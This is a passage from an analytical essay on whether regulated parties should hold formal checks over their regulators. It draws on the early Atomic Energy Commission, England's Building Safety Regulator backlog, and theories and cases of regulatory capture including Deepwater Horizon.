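Three weeks before the hearing, Lilienthal had learned from Clark Clifford, a presidential adviser, that Truman was determined to keep the weapons in civilian hands. The budget director had also told Lilienthal that he opposed the transfer. Hewlett and Duncan conclude that Lilienthal had, in effect, chosen the best moment for the meeting. The outcome should therefore not be seen as a careful verdict on Bradbury's evidence. Access and timing matter as well as argument in an appeal to a politician, and on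 this occasion the new body had better access than the community trying to check it.

The armed forces' pressure nevertheless improved how the commission worked. On 1 April 1948 Nichols warned the commissioners, at a joint meeting with his committee, that the Berlin crisis might lead to war. The next morning the commission's general manager flew to New Mexico to work out how to hand over weapons in an emergency, and he returned confident that there would be "absolutely no delay". The Soviet threat probably did more than the statute to prompt this response, but the committee gave the officers a regular place to raise the danger with people who could act on it.

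Truman's decision to keep nuclear weapons in civilian custody did not last. The first break came during the Korean War, and from the Eisenhower administration onward the military held nearly every weapon in the stockpile, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* from The President and the Bomb. Because the President always had the final decision, a later president could give the armed forces the custody an earlier one had refused them, and Congress did not have to change the law.

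### Ordinary business and the hydrogen bomb

Most of the committee's work never reached the President. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Minutes of Forty-Seventh Conference* (1950) record one of twelve joint meetings that year. On 26 July 1950, a month into the Korean War, the commission and the committee discussed whether to hold the next weapon tests in the Pacific or in the continental United States, and how each choice would affect the war, radiation hazards and the weapons programme. They also discussed how to divide uranium with Britain. Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman, read out a draft letter about protecting a uranium mine in the Belgian Congo and asked the committee to check the letter's statements about the Defense Department's actions. Robert LeBaron, a member of the committee, suggested that the commission write to the President about the need for the tests, and the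 commission put off deciding how to proceed. The minutes show the two bodies exchanging facts, with no sign that the officers were dictating to the commission.

Some officers wanted more than a right of appeal. Late in 1948 Carpenter had explored an amendment to give the armed forces direct representation on the commission, as the House had wanted in 1946. Hewlett and Duncan report that one commissioner, Lewis Strauss, found the idea interesting, but nobody could see how to raise it without reviving the quarrel over civilian control. A right of appeal can therefore lead its holders to ask for a vote, particularly after they lose.

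After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Strauss and others wanted an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would get much of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be far more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. The General Advisory Committee, made up of scientists, met from 28 to 30 October, and all eight members present advised against an urgent programme. Six thought the United States should never build the weapon, while Fermi and Rabi thought it should promise not to build it if other countries promised the same.

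Oppenheimer's advisory committee objected to the hydrogen bomb on technical grounds: nobody had a design known to work, and making its materials would take reactor capacity away from ordinary atomic bombs. Members also argued that a weapon with no practical limit on its power would mainly kill civilians. In 1948 Oppenheimer had kept the committee out of the policy question of custody. On the hydrogen bomb, it gave moral and political advice for which section 2(b) provided no obvious authority, and opponents could accept the members' physics while discounting the rest.

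Three of the five commissioners, including Lilienthal, agreed with the committee that the country should not go ahead. The commission sent its divided views to Truman in November, so the scientists' advice reached him, but only because the commission chose to pass it on. If the commissioners had rejected the advice, the committee could not have taken it further.

The military did not need its right of appeal under section 2(c) in this dispute. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported developing the hydrogen bomb, and the Secretary of Defense sat with Lilienthal and the Secretary of State on the small group that advised Truman. Influential members of Congress also pressed for the weapon. On 31 January 1950 Truman directed the commission to continue work on it. The scientists lost even though a majority of the commission sympathized with them, as the officers had lost the custody dispute even with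 a statutory right of appeal. In both cases a President with strong views made the decision, and the formal powers mainly determined who was guaranteed a hearing.

Later events partly vindicated the committee's technical doubts. The design under discussion came to look less promising in the first half of 1950. In early 1951, new ideas at Los Alamos, to which Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller both contributed, led to a different design, and the United States detonated its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The experts had judged the existing design well but could not foresee its replacement. Advisers on a fast-moving technology will often be in that position, so a veto based on their technical assessment could remain in force after the assessment is out of date.

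### A public customer rather than a private industry

The case is a poor guide to regulating companies in several respects. First, the commission owned the technology. Under the 1946 Act, this included all the plutonium and enriched uranium and the country's plants for producing nuclear material, apart from small research facilities. The commission also had the laboratories. When the armed forces claimed that they could look after the stockpile, it could ask Bradbury, who knew more about the bombs than they did. A regulator that depends on a company for access to its product has no such expert of its own and may be unable to tell whether the company's objections are sound.

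The armed forces were also a public customer. They had their own ambitions, including larger arsenals and control over them, but they had no profits to protect and could not move abroad or stop investing. Their duty to defend the country gave the President a reason to hear their appeals that a firm's loss of income would not. He appointed both the commissioners and the service secretaries, and was responsible for both civilian control and national defence. If a company appealed, he would have to choose between a public body and a private interest that might also be lobbying him.

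The statute does not explain all of the difference between the two committees' positions. The officers represented organisations that could speak through a cabinet member with or without section 2(c), while the scientists had only their reputations. Because of secrecy, few outsiders could examine either side's evidence, whereas a regulator of an ordinary industry might publish much of it.

### Promoting reactors and regulating them

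According to Legal Planet's *The Federal Government Has Always Shaped the Energy System* (2017), the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors for the first time, under federal licence. The Atomic Energy Commission issued the licences, but it was also supposed to help the new industry grow, and it paid for much of the research the industry depended on.

A body that both regulates and promotes an industry has a conflict in almost every decision about safety. If its engineers suspect that a reactor's emergency cooling system might fail, it should order more tests and perhaps delay the licence, but delay or public doubt could discourage utilities from ordering the reactors it is supposed to promote. Even honest commissioners could give an applicant the benefit of the doubt, because they had a legal duty to encourage the technology and had spent years working for its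 success.

During the 1960s and early 1970s, critics attacked the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant location and the environment. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that it had failed to apply a new federal environmental law properly to nuclear plants. At hearings on emergency cooling that began in 1972, experts from the commission's own laboratories questioned the evidence behind its rules. Their testimony mattered because they belonged to the technical community but owned no reactors, so they would have had no voice if only utilities had been allowed to check the commission.

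Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act, which the President signed on 11 October 1974. By the U.S. Department of Energy's count, the commission had overseen nuclear energy for 28 years. The act gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research, development and weapons production to the Energy Research and Development Administration. Criticism of the commission as a regulator was a large part of the reason, but the oil embargo of 1973 had also made Congress want one agency to develop energy of every kind.

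The reactor owners never had a right of appeal like the Military Liaison Committee's. The commission favoured them largely because Congress had given it the task of promoting nuclear power in 1954. To correct this, Congress later took that task away from the people who issued the licences.

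## The case for a check by those who are governed

A regulator can do harm by hearing too little from the people it oversees. It can forbid a safe product, or leave a dangerous one in place while it considers an application to replace it. These harms are a reason to give an industry some formal power over its regulator, even though the Atomic Energy Commission favoured reactor owners who had none. The argument for such a check has five premises: the governed know things the regulator does not; they notice its mistakes before anyone else can; officials err towards caution because they get more blame for accidents than for delay; anyone subject to power deserves reasons and a hearing; and people comply more readily with rules they helped to make. These premises differ in strength and in how much power they would justify.

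### What operators and engineers know

Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that an industry usually has information nobody else has, and has more reason to share it with a friendly regulator. Her main example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator. Since 1975 it has waived sanctions for airlines and their staff when they report safety problems, except for crimes and for problems an airline discloses because an inspection is coming. In 2001 the FAA also promised in a regulation not to release the reports or use them to punish anyone. One researcher counted about 900,000 reports, and the GAO thought the FAA could not get the information any other way. Fatal accidents had become much rarer since the 1960s, but Reiss does not attribute this to the reports, because so much else had changed.

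One objection is that the people who know most about an industry also have the most reason to mislead its regulator. A friendly regulator may also stop acting on what it learns. An FAA inspector apparently warned about cracks in Southwest Airlines aircraft as early as 2003. According to Reiss, nothing happened, because the FAA's principal maintenance inspector was close to the airline's managers. FAA staff even told the airline when to expect inspections.

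A defender of the premise can reply that biased people still supply useful facts, especially when they report their own failures, and economists have worked out some of the conditions under which biased advice is worth having. However, the FAA's programme gave the airlines no power over its rules, and offered them protection from punishment in exchange for information. A regulator can therefore get much of what the governed know without giving them a check, although engineers who see that a draft rule is mistaken still need some way to tell the regulator.

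### Who notices a new regulator's mistakes

England's Building Safety Regulator (BSR) is a good test of the second premise. On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats with combustible cladding, killed 72 people. Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026) reproduces a debate in which the chair of a House of Lords committee recalled that the old rules had often let builders choose their own regulator, which created a commercial incentive not to be strict. The Building Safety Act 2022 made the BSR responsible for residential buildings at least seven storeys or 18 metres tall. Builders must get its approval for their designs before starting work, at a stage called gateway 2. The law gives the BSR 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks to decide on work to an existing one.

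Developers soon noticed that approval was taking much longer. Gardiner, in *What the delays at the Building Safety Regulator mean for high-rise development*, reports that Unite, a large student-housing company, told investors that the gateways were adding about six months to its projects. Some members of the Home Builders Federation had waited about a year. The Fire Industry Association, a trade body, then made a freedom of information request. According to FPA's *FOI reveals number of Gateway 2 applications approved by BSR*, the BSR had received 1,018 applications between October 2023 and mid-September 2024, approved 146 and rejected 25. The status of the other 847 was unknown. A law firm made another request, and Irwin Mitchell's *Regulator Taking Twice As Long To Approve High Rise Developments In England* (2025) reported that decisions took almost half a year on average.

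A spokeswoman for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then included the BSR, was more positive. In Construction Enquirer's *Safety Regulator misses deadline to clear Gateway 2 backlog*, she said that complex new projects were taking 16 or 17 weeks on average by February 2025, and attributed the earlier delays to projects that the BSR had inherited from a failed private inspection company. But the BSR's first official figures showed an average of 36 weeks for new buildings, according to Morby in *BSR backlog swells as new build approvals run to 36 weeks*.

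The developers were therefore early, and closer to the truth than the HSE, but they were not the only people to notice the delays. Residents of unsafe blocks were waiting for the BSR to approve repairs, and one leaseholder told the Lords committee that her neighbours "have quite simply had enough". The BSR also knew when each application had arrived and when it had decided it. If the law had made it publish those dates from the start, anyone could have seen the backlog growing.

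Developers also understood the delay better than they understood its cause. Andy Roe, whom ministers brought in to chair the BSR's new board, explained the cause to the Lords Industry and Regulators Committee in October 2025 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). The original process set aside six of the 12 weeks just to assemble a team of specialists for each application. The specialists came from councils and private firms, which had other work for them. Only about 450 inspectors in the country had the highest qualification and were not in management. By the time Roe gave evidence, the median decision took 43 weeks, and 48 in London.

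Ministers made the main correction. On 30 June 2025 they announced new leaders, a faster approval process and a plan to take the BSR out of the HSE. The new managers hired their own specialists and put new-build applications through a central unit. Parliament added pressure. The Lords inquiry began on 17 June, before the ministers' announcement, according to UK Parliament's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2025), and the committee's chair credits another peer, Lord Best, with raising the alarm. In December the committee called the waiting times "unacceptable", according to Tuahene's *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords* (2025). The BSR left the HSE on 27 January 2026 but gained no new powers, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026). Industry helped write new guidance but had no vote on any of these changes.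 It was dismissive at first, and everyone interviewed for Building's *Evidence being heard by a House of Lords inquiry exposes fundamental flaws* thought the June reforms barely addressed the problems.

That was too gloomy, at least about new buildings. The BSR made more than 700 gateway 2 decisions in the last quarter of 2025, up from just over 200 in the first, according to Inside Housing's *BSR triples its rate of Gateway 2 decisions*. The BSR's *Building control approval application data* (2026) shows that it approved 92 per cent of the applications it decided in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. Median times were 20 weeks for new buildings, 32 for repairs to unsafe blocks and 30 for refurbishments, all far beyond the legal limits. The BSR still had 183 live applications for new buildings and conversions, compared with 152 new-build applications in its *Building control approval application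 data, October 2025* (2025), although some developers had rushed to apply before a new levy took effect. *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reports that the number of buildings awaiting cladding work had grown by 12 per cent since January.

Those who are governed do notice some mistakes early, particularly delays that cost them money, but others can notice them too if the regulator has to publish its figures. A developer's complaint is a good reason to look at those figures, but it is a poor substitute for them because the same developer would probably also complain about a strict rule that worked.

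### Blame for accidents and blame for delay

An official who approves a building that later burns may have to explain the decision to a public inquiry, but if the official delays a safe building for a year, the families who would have lived there may never learn whom to blame. Even a conscientious official therefore has a reason to ask for one more report. This extra caution can also be dangerous, because a block keeps its old cladding while it waits for permission to replace it.

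The BSR's delays look like an example, but Roe's explanation points more to bad organisation than to fear. The BSR's demands on builders are better evidence. The Lords committee agreed that builders should settle the important features before starting, since under the old system they could change them during construction. But its chair told the House that the BSR had "overcorrected" by demanding so much of the design in advance. The committee proposed approval in stages, with work starting once the fire and structural features were fixed. Dame Judith Hackitt, whose review after the fire had recommended the new system, supported the idea of further stages, according to HBD Online's *Lords call for changes to Building Safety Regulator approvals*.

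The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce blamed caution more directly. The British government set it up in 2025 under John Fingleton, an economist who had run the Office of Fair Trading. Its final report that November described nuclear regulation as averse to risk and more concerned with process than with outcomes. The example that drew most attention was Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, where measures to protect fish would cost about £700 million. The taskforce cited an estimate that one measure, an underwater acoustic deterrent, would save 0.083 Atlantic salmon a year, or one every 12 years. The same estimate included 528 twaite shad a year, so quoting only the salmon figure understates the device's benefit. The example is also better evidence of disproportionate cost than of officials' fear of blame, because the requirement stemmed from environmental law.

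Developers had complained about nuclear regulation for years before ministers commissioned the taskforce. The government accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle within days and allowed two years to carry them out, so about a year remained in late 2026. Conservation groups and opponents of nuclear power objected that the taskforce was blaming protective rules for cost overruns that had other causes.

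Safety campaigners made a similar reply about the BSR. In July 2025 Giles Grover of End Our Cladding Scandal, a residents' campaign, told the Lords he was uncomfortable seeing the delays "being weaponised by the developers" while the government was trying to get 1.5 million homes built. The BSR had rejected many applications for good reason. Some applicants could not show how their building would avoid collapse, and others had submitted computer models in which smoke flowed into the fire exits. Liam Spender of the Leasehold Knowledge Partnership, a charity, thought the developers' complaints had a real basis, but that some might be excuses for housing shortages that had other causes. The Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) for that session records that both men feared regulatory capture, the main objection to any check by industry.

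A regulator can also be blamed for being too slow. By the middle of 2025 ministers with a housing target were under pressure over the BSR's delays, and they replaced its leaders. A witness for the regulator had earlier defended gateway 2 to a Lords committee as a "hard stop", according to a UK Parliament transcript. In October Roe told the same committee that the BSR was "not a hard-stop regulator" and was there to enable the safe construction of homes. It now opens its announcements with its approval rate. Nobody can tell yet whether this is a sensible correction or the start of the opposite mistake, because by November 2026 no new building that had passed gateway 2 had reached the final check before people move in.

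Officials' incentives depend on who is angry with them, and after a disaster they probably lean towards caution. But the industry will not necessarily favour the right level of caution either, because a builder collects the profit when the flats are sold and other people bear the risk.

### Reasons and a hearing

If an official can take away a person's licence or livelihood, that person deserves to know why and to have a chance to answer. Unlike the premises about knowledge and mistakes, this one holds whether or not the hearing improves the decision. A regulator that was right 99 times in 100 would still owe all 100 applicants an explanation.

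Early applicants to the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) often did not understand what information it wanted, and it did not communicate clearly with them about their projects. The committee's chair said it was unreasonable to expect applicants to meet a standard when nobody had made clear how the BSR would assess it or what a successful application looked like.

One might object that a large developer can hire lawyers to obtain the regulator's reasons, so it is not in the position of a citizen facing the state alone. A more serious difficulty is that the regulator has power over many other people. Spender lives on an estate with four high-risk blocks, each of which needed a £15,000 safety report. The leaseholders paid perhaps £300 or £400 each, but the BSR dealt with the freeholder or its managing agent, which was not spending its own money. The BSR had a residents' panel, but it included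 someone from a large managing agent, and Grover doubted that the panel had had any meaningful effect. He sat on a separate advisory committee, where someone reminded him that its job was to advise rather than to scrutinise.

The premise avoids this difficulty if it covers everyone whom a decision seriously affects. An open right to comment, like the American one, already includes all of them. But the premise then gives weaker support to a special check by industry, since the leaseholders have at least as good a claim to a hearing as the developer.

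### Compliance with rules people helped to write

A regulator can't watch everyone, so it depends on people following the rules when no inspector is present. Reiss argues that voluntary compliance is cheaper than enforcement and can work better, and that industry can warn a regulator about a rule's unintended effects. People who helped write a rule will also know its purpose and find it harder to call unfair. However, her article proposes research and offers no new data.

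The BSR's experience is at least consistent with her view. After it produced guidance with industry and began talking more to applicants, its approval rate for new buildings rose from 39 per cent in August 2025 to 91 per cent, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator approves seven in 10 Gateway 3 applications*. The BSR also says that well-prepared applications move about 50 per cent faster than poor ones. But the guidance arrived at the same time as new staff and a new process, and approval rates leave out applications that never reached a decision. FIS (2026) counted 300 of these between May and August 2026, or 47 per cent of those received. Most were for refurbishments, and only 15 were for new buildings. The BSR decided 45 new-build applications, so counting those 15 as failures would lower the new-build approval rate to about two-thirds.

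Compliance can also be high because the rules require little of firms. A regulator that let builders write the fire code might find that every building met it. To learn whether the builders' participation had helped, the regulator would have to look at fires and defects as well as compliance records.

### What the best rated competition authorities have in common

The general case for a check would be stronger if being answerable made regulators better at their work, and there is some reason to expect that it does. Psychologists such as Philip Tetlock have found that people process information more carefully when they expect to justify themselves to others. Their subjects were mostly individuals, though, and an organisation may behave differently.

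Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop tested the idea on organisations in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*. They studied the competition authorities, which police cartels and mergers, of 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. They scored formal independence from politicians on 18 features of the law, drawn mainly from Gilardi's index. They scored accountability on 11 features, including whether the authority had to send plans, budgets and reports to the government or parliament, and whether parliament could question its head. Their definition of accountability is looser than Bovens's because it does not require that anyone be able to impose consequences.

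The measure of quality came from the Global Competition Review, a trade publication that gives each authority between one and five stars. It surveys lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities, and its staff then adjust the results using interviews and data on budgets and cases. Only about one in seven of the experts it identified replied. Some of them work for the companies under investigation, so the ratings partly reflect the views of the governed. But authorities score higher for pursuing politically awkward cases and winning in court, which should limit any bias toward lenient authorities.

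Hanretty and Koop assumed that an authority's underlying quality depends on its features and its country, and that the authority gains stars as this quality passes successive thresholds. In their preferred model, which controls for staff numbers, legal powers and the general effectiveness of government, each extra point of independence was associated with 0.76 more points on the quality scale (standard error 0.24). Moving an otherwise average authority's independence into the top fifth raised its chance of four stars or more from 20 per cent to just over 40 per cent.

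By contrast, a similar move up the accountability scale cut the chance of four stars to 11.6 per cent, although this effect was not statistically significant in every version of the model. Reporting duties may take up time, or authorities may anticipate what politicians want, which would bring back political influence. Accountability also did not increase the benefit of independence. The study found no effect from an authority's years of experience (-0.08, standard error 0.32), but the estimate is so imprecise that it is only weak evidence against the idea that new regulators make more mistakes.

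All of this concerns accountability to politicians, mostly through routine reports, so it bears only indirectly on a check by industry, which would involve different people and usually a specific decision. The study does give a reason to doubt that another annual report, to a panel of firms or anyone else, would improve a regulator. Hanretty and Koop add that capture is much more likely in a regulator that oversees a single industry than in a competition authority, which oversees the whole economy.

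### A hearing or a veto

An industry's superior knowledge does not justify giving it a veto, because it could block a rule without sharing what it knows. The right of those who are governed to hear the reasons for a rule doesn't justify a veto either, because builders with a veto could overrule residents who have the same right. And if taking part in rulemaking makes firms more likely to comply, a veto might improve compliance for the wrong reason, since firms would consent only to rules they were already willing to follow.

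The premises about early mistakes and fear of blame do support something stronger than a hearing. Officials may be slow to admit a failure, and one who fears blame can listen to complaints and still not act. But a veto would not have helped the BSR's applicants, who needed approvals, because it could only have blocked decisions. Published decision times would have helped, along with a quick way to take an overdue application to someone who also has to answer for unbuilt homes and unrepaired blocks. The Military Liaison Committee's right of appeal usefully covered failures to act. In England ministers did step in, but more than a year and a half after the first applications.

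The case for a power to block is strongest when a rule might itself cause an accident. If the engineers at a battery plant have evidence that the required full discharge makes a fire more likely, waiting for the regulator's next review could be dangerous. They could reasonably have a right to suspend the rule for a few weeks while an independent expert examines the cells. The suspension would need to end on a fixed date, and the engineers would have to hand over their evidence at the start. Otherwise, the plant's owners could use the same right to delay any inspection that cost them money.

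## The case against: how industries capture regulators

Opponents of industry checks expect firms to routinely turn even reasonable checks to their own ends, as the owners of a battery plant would if they used a safety suspension to put off an expensive inspection. They argue that firms already have too much influence over regulators through jobs, information and personal ties, and that a formal power would add to it. The result is called regulatory capture, though people often use the term loosely and as an insult. Baxter, in *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, compares some of these people to a losing boxer who insists he was robbed, and notes that they may make the accusation even when the regulator decided correctly.

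### What would count as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly, as a process that repeatedly turns regulation, as written or as applied, away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, a regulator that favours an industry by mistake is not captured, and a rule that suits some firms does not prove capture. For example, large American textile companies stopped objecting to limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. One economist presumed that they now liked the cost the rule imposed on newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might also have lasted because the public supported it, or because American institutions make any rule hard to change.

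Anyone who alleges capture should therefore say what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute it, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. Because a motive alone is not enough, they should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, hard enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Writing for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining the public interest by the statutes an elected legislature has passed, since courts already compare agencies' decisions with them. That works less well if the industry helped to shape the statute, which he and Moss accept can happen.

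Even suspicious cases can fail these tests. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over credit card late fees that she said broke state law. While the case was in the courts, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main supervisor of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Federal law let a bank charge interest under the rules of its home state, and Citibank had put its card business in South Dakota. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes the episode as part of the office's long campaign to free national banks from state restrictions, but he does not claim to have proved capture. Officials might have believed that a single set of rules would make credit cheaper, or they might have read the statute as counting late fees as interest.

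Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a battery rule would be worth $100 million a year to the public if the regulator wrote it without pressure. If industry pressure cuts that to $60 million, Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If the industry distorts the rule so much that it does more harm than good, the capture is strong, and the public would gain if the government abolished or replaced the rule. Carpenter and Moss suspect weak capture is fairly common, but think critics who find any capture at all are too quick to recommend scrapping the regulation.

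Early writers mostly feared that firms would obtain rules to keep out competitors. Recent accusations more often concern what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to weaken rules or leave them unenforced. An industry veto would suit corrosive capture, since the industry could use it to block costly rules but not to write rules that keep out newcomers.

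In *Regulatory Capture*, Hempling (2014), who advises American utility commissions, instead defines capture by the regulator's attitude. He considers regulators captured when they are constantly open to persuasion by who is speaking rather than by the merits of the argument. This can happen without any pressure from the industry. He excludes bribery, which he calls corruption. His definition describes a real failing, but attitudes are hard to observe. An agency could also meet the definition only because its legislature had left it with too few staff to set its own priorities.

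### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The article became the best-known statement of the idea of regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

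To illustrate his reasoning, suppose a rule would protect five battery companies from new competitors. Each year it would earn each company an extra $10 million and cost 30 million households $2 each. The households would lose $60 million and the companies would gain $50 million, so the rule would make the country poorer. But no household would spend an afternoon studying battery policy to save $2, while each company could spend $1 million on lobbying and still gain $9 million in the first year. If a legislator refuses such favours to ten industries, all ten may fund an opponent's campaign, but the voters who mildly dislike each favour will probably not notice the refusal.

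Stigler thought that most industries would rather have the state's power to compel than its money, because new firms would arrive to share a subsidy. He estimated that quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year, although the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Some of his statistical evidence came from the weight limits that states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the states, limits were looser where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. The length of railway hauls, the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads together accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only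 a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He acknowledged that a similar study of which occupations obtained licensing laws gave weaker results.

The theory explains why an organised industry often beats a scattered public, but Stigler went further by proposing to infer a law's true purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss object that almost any policy makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. They also point to regulation that has made food safer and air cleaner, often by placing burdens on well-organised industries. Stigler acknowledged such burdens but considered them exceptions.

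His argument matters for the design of a new regulator even if it explains only some regulation. Giving the industry a reserved seat or a right of appeal would help the group that already finds it easiest to organise. The households in the example would gain far more from a representative of their own, because none of them would pay for one individually.

### Careers, paperwork and company

An official who hopes to work for a bank one day has a reason not to antagonise banks. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. Hempling blames pay for much of the movement between regulators and industry. Utility commissions train young specialists at public expense and then lose them to companies that pay more for their skills, so most moves are from commission to company. The prospect of an industry job does not always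 encourage leniency, though, because firms may pay most for a thorough knowledge of the rules, which a strict official can demonstrate as well as a lenient one.

Officials can also fear losing their current jobs. Hempling once suggested to a state commission that it let other companies compete to replace an unresponsive electricity utility, and the officials replied that they would all be out of work. Carpenter and Moss cite economic models in which a regulator who wants to serve the public gives in because the industry threatens political or legal retaliation.

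A firm can also influence a regulator by overwhelming it with information, which the law professor Wendy Wagner called information capture. An American court may strike down a rule if the agency has ignored an important comment, so a company has an incentive to send in all the technical material it can find. The agency's staff spend their time answering it, and residents' groups that cannot afford an engineer drop out because they can no longer follow the argument. Eventually, the companies that sent in the material may be the only ones still able to criticise the rule. The comment process does not reliably protect the public even when the public takes part. When the Comptroller's office proposed in 2003 to override more state banking laws, it received over 2,700 letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the office kept the core of it.

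Kwak adds a less deliberate kind of influence, which he calls cultural capture. People trust members of their own group, defer to those of higher status and listen to those they meet socially, so regulators may come to share an industry's view without hoping for anything in return. He cites experiments for each of these tendencies. Officers training in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other officers, although the army had formed the platoons at random. Researchers in another study named some participants "stars", supposedly for their performance in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random, and other people offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

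None of these participants was regulating anybody, and officials have lawyers, colleagues and written procedures to restrain their sympathies. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that data on officials' social lives are hard to find. His mechanism still deserves attention because it would work on honest people, so rules against bribery or against taking a job with a regulated firm would do little to stop it.

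### Does youth protect a regulator?

The political scientist Marver Bernstein thought regulators are most vigorous when young. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), he described a life cycle that begins with a public campaign against some abuse. The campaign produces an agency with a crusading staff, little experience and untested powers. The industry keeps paying attention to the agency after the public loses interest. The agency settles into routine, avoids conflict and comes to see its task as keeping the industry healthy, until in old age it mostly protects established firms.

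His best-known evidence concerns the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads. Five years later, a railroad president, Charles Perkins, was considering seeking the repeal of the law behind it. The corporate lawyer Richard Olney, who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised him that the railroads should use the commission rather than destroy it. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising almost in name only. He expected it to lean further towards the railroads' view as it grew older, and to become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

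Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since, and a senator has read it out in Congress. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one interested lawyer predicted. It is some evidence of what the industry's advisers intended, but no evidence that the railroads acted on the advice or that the commission did what Olney expected. Olney also said supervision was weak because the courts had limited the commission's powers. Early losses in court can make a new regulator harmless to an industry even if the industry has not captured it.

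Policy Exchange's *Capture of independent sectoral regulators* (2013) goes much further, claiming without giving evidence that the railroads secured the appointment of a chairman who had worked for them as a lawyer, and that the commission soon coordinated their cartel. Historians disagree about how far the railroads benefited. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that many railroad leaders wanted federal regulation because competition kept breaking their private agreements on rates and they feared harsher state laws. Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) argues nearly the opposite about the years after 1906, when Congress gave the commission power to set maximum rates. In Martin's account, the commission refused rate increases the railroads needed as their costs rose, which deprived them of investment. Both could be right about part of the history, since an industry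 may ask for a regulator and later regret it. But an industry's support for regulation does not prove capture, because shippers also wanted steadier and fairer rates.

Other agencies fit Bernstein's pattern no better. Stigler wrote in 1971 that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a new airline start a major route network since it began work in 1938, so if the board was captured, it never had the vigorous early period that Bernstein described. Carpenter and Moss regard it as perhaps the closest thing to a proven American case of capture, but say that even here the proof of what the airlines did is incomplete. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, started with a different outlook from the older bank regulators. Kwak describes a visit its founding team made to a large bank in 2010. A bank executive introduced himself to a man who worked for one of the bank's existing regulators,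 thinking he was part of the team, and the man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

The anecdote suggests that an agency's purpose may matter more than its age. People who join an agency founded to protect consumers probably expect to argue with banks, while people hired to keep banks sound may see bankers as partners. A new regulator can choose its purpose and first staff accordingly, which an old one cannot easily do.

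### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a blowout in a BP oil well destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a spill that lasted 87 days. The federal Minerals Management Service regulated safety on offshore rigs, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected royalties from them. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and licensed reactors.

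In its January 2011 report, the commission that President Obama appointed to investigate found that the agency had relied heavily on technical standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, and had copied many of them into its own regulations. Any weakness in the copied standards therefore became part of federal law. The institute was also the industry's main lobbyist in Washington and regularly resisted rules that would raise its members' costs. People in the industry told the commission that the standards had come to describe what almost every operator could already manage rather than the best available practice.

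Federal regulations also did not require an important test or explain how to interpret it, and neither did the industry's standards. The crew ran this test before the blowout, lowering the pressure in the well to see whether the cement at the bottom would hold back the oil and gas, and misread the result. In 1991 the agency had considered requiring companies to adopt a formal system for managing safety. The petroleum institute produced a voluntary version instead, and the agency left it voluntary until after the disaster, when it made the institute's document compulsory.

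This history comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's tests than most accusations do. The law required safe operations, the rules fell short of that, and the industry had openly worked to keep them light. But the government had its own reasons to accommodate the industry. Christopher Carrigan, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, doubts that capture explains the agency's conduct and gives more weight to politicians of both parties, who wanted oil production and the revenue it brought. The agency also had too few experts, and officials who cannot write a drilling standard will borrow one even if nobody lobbies them.

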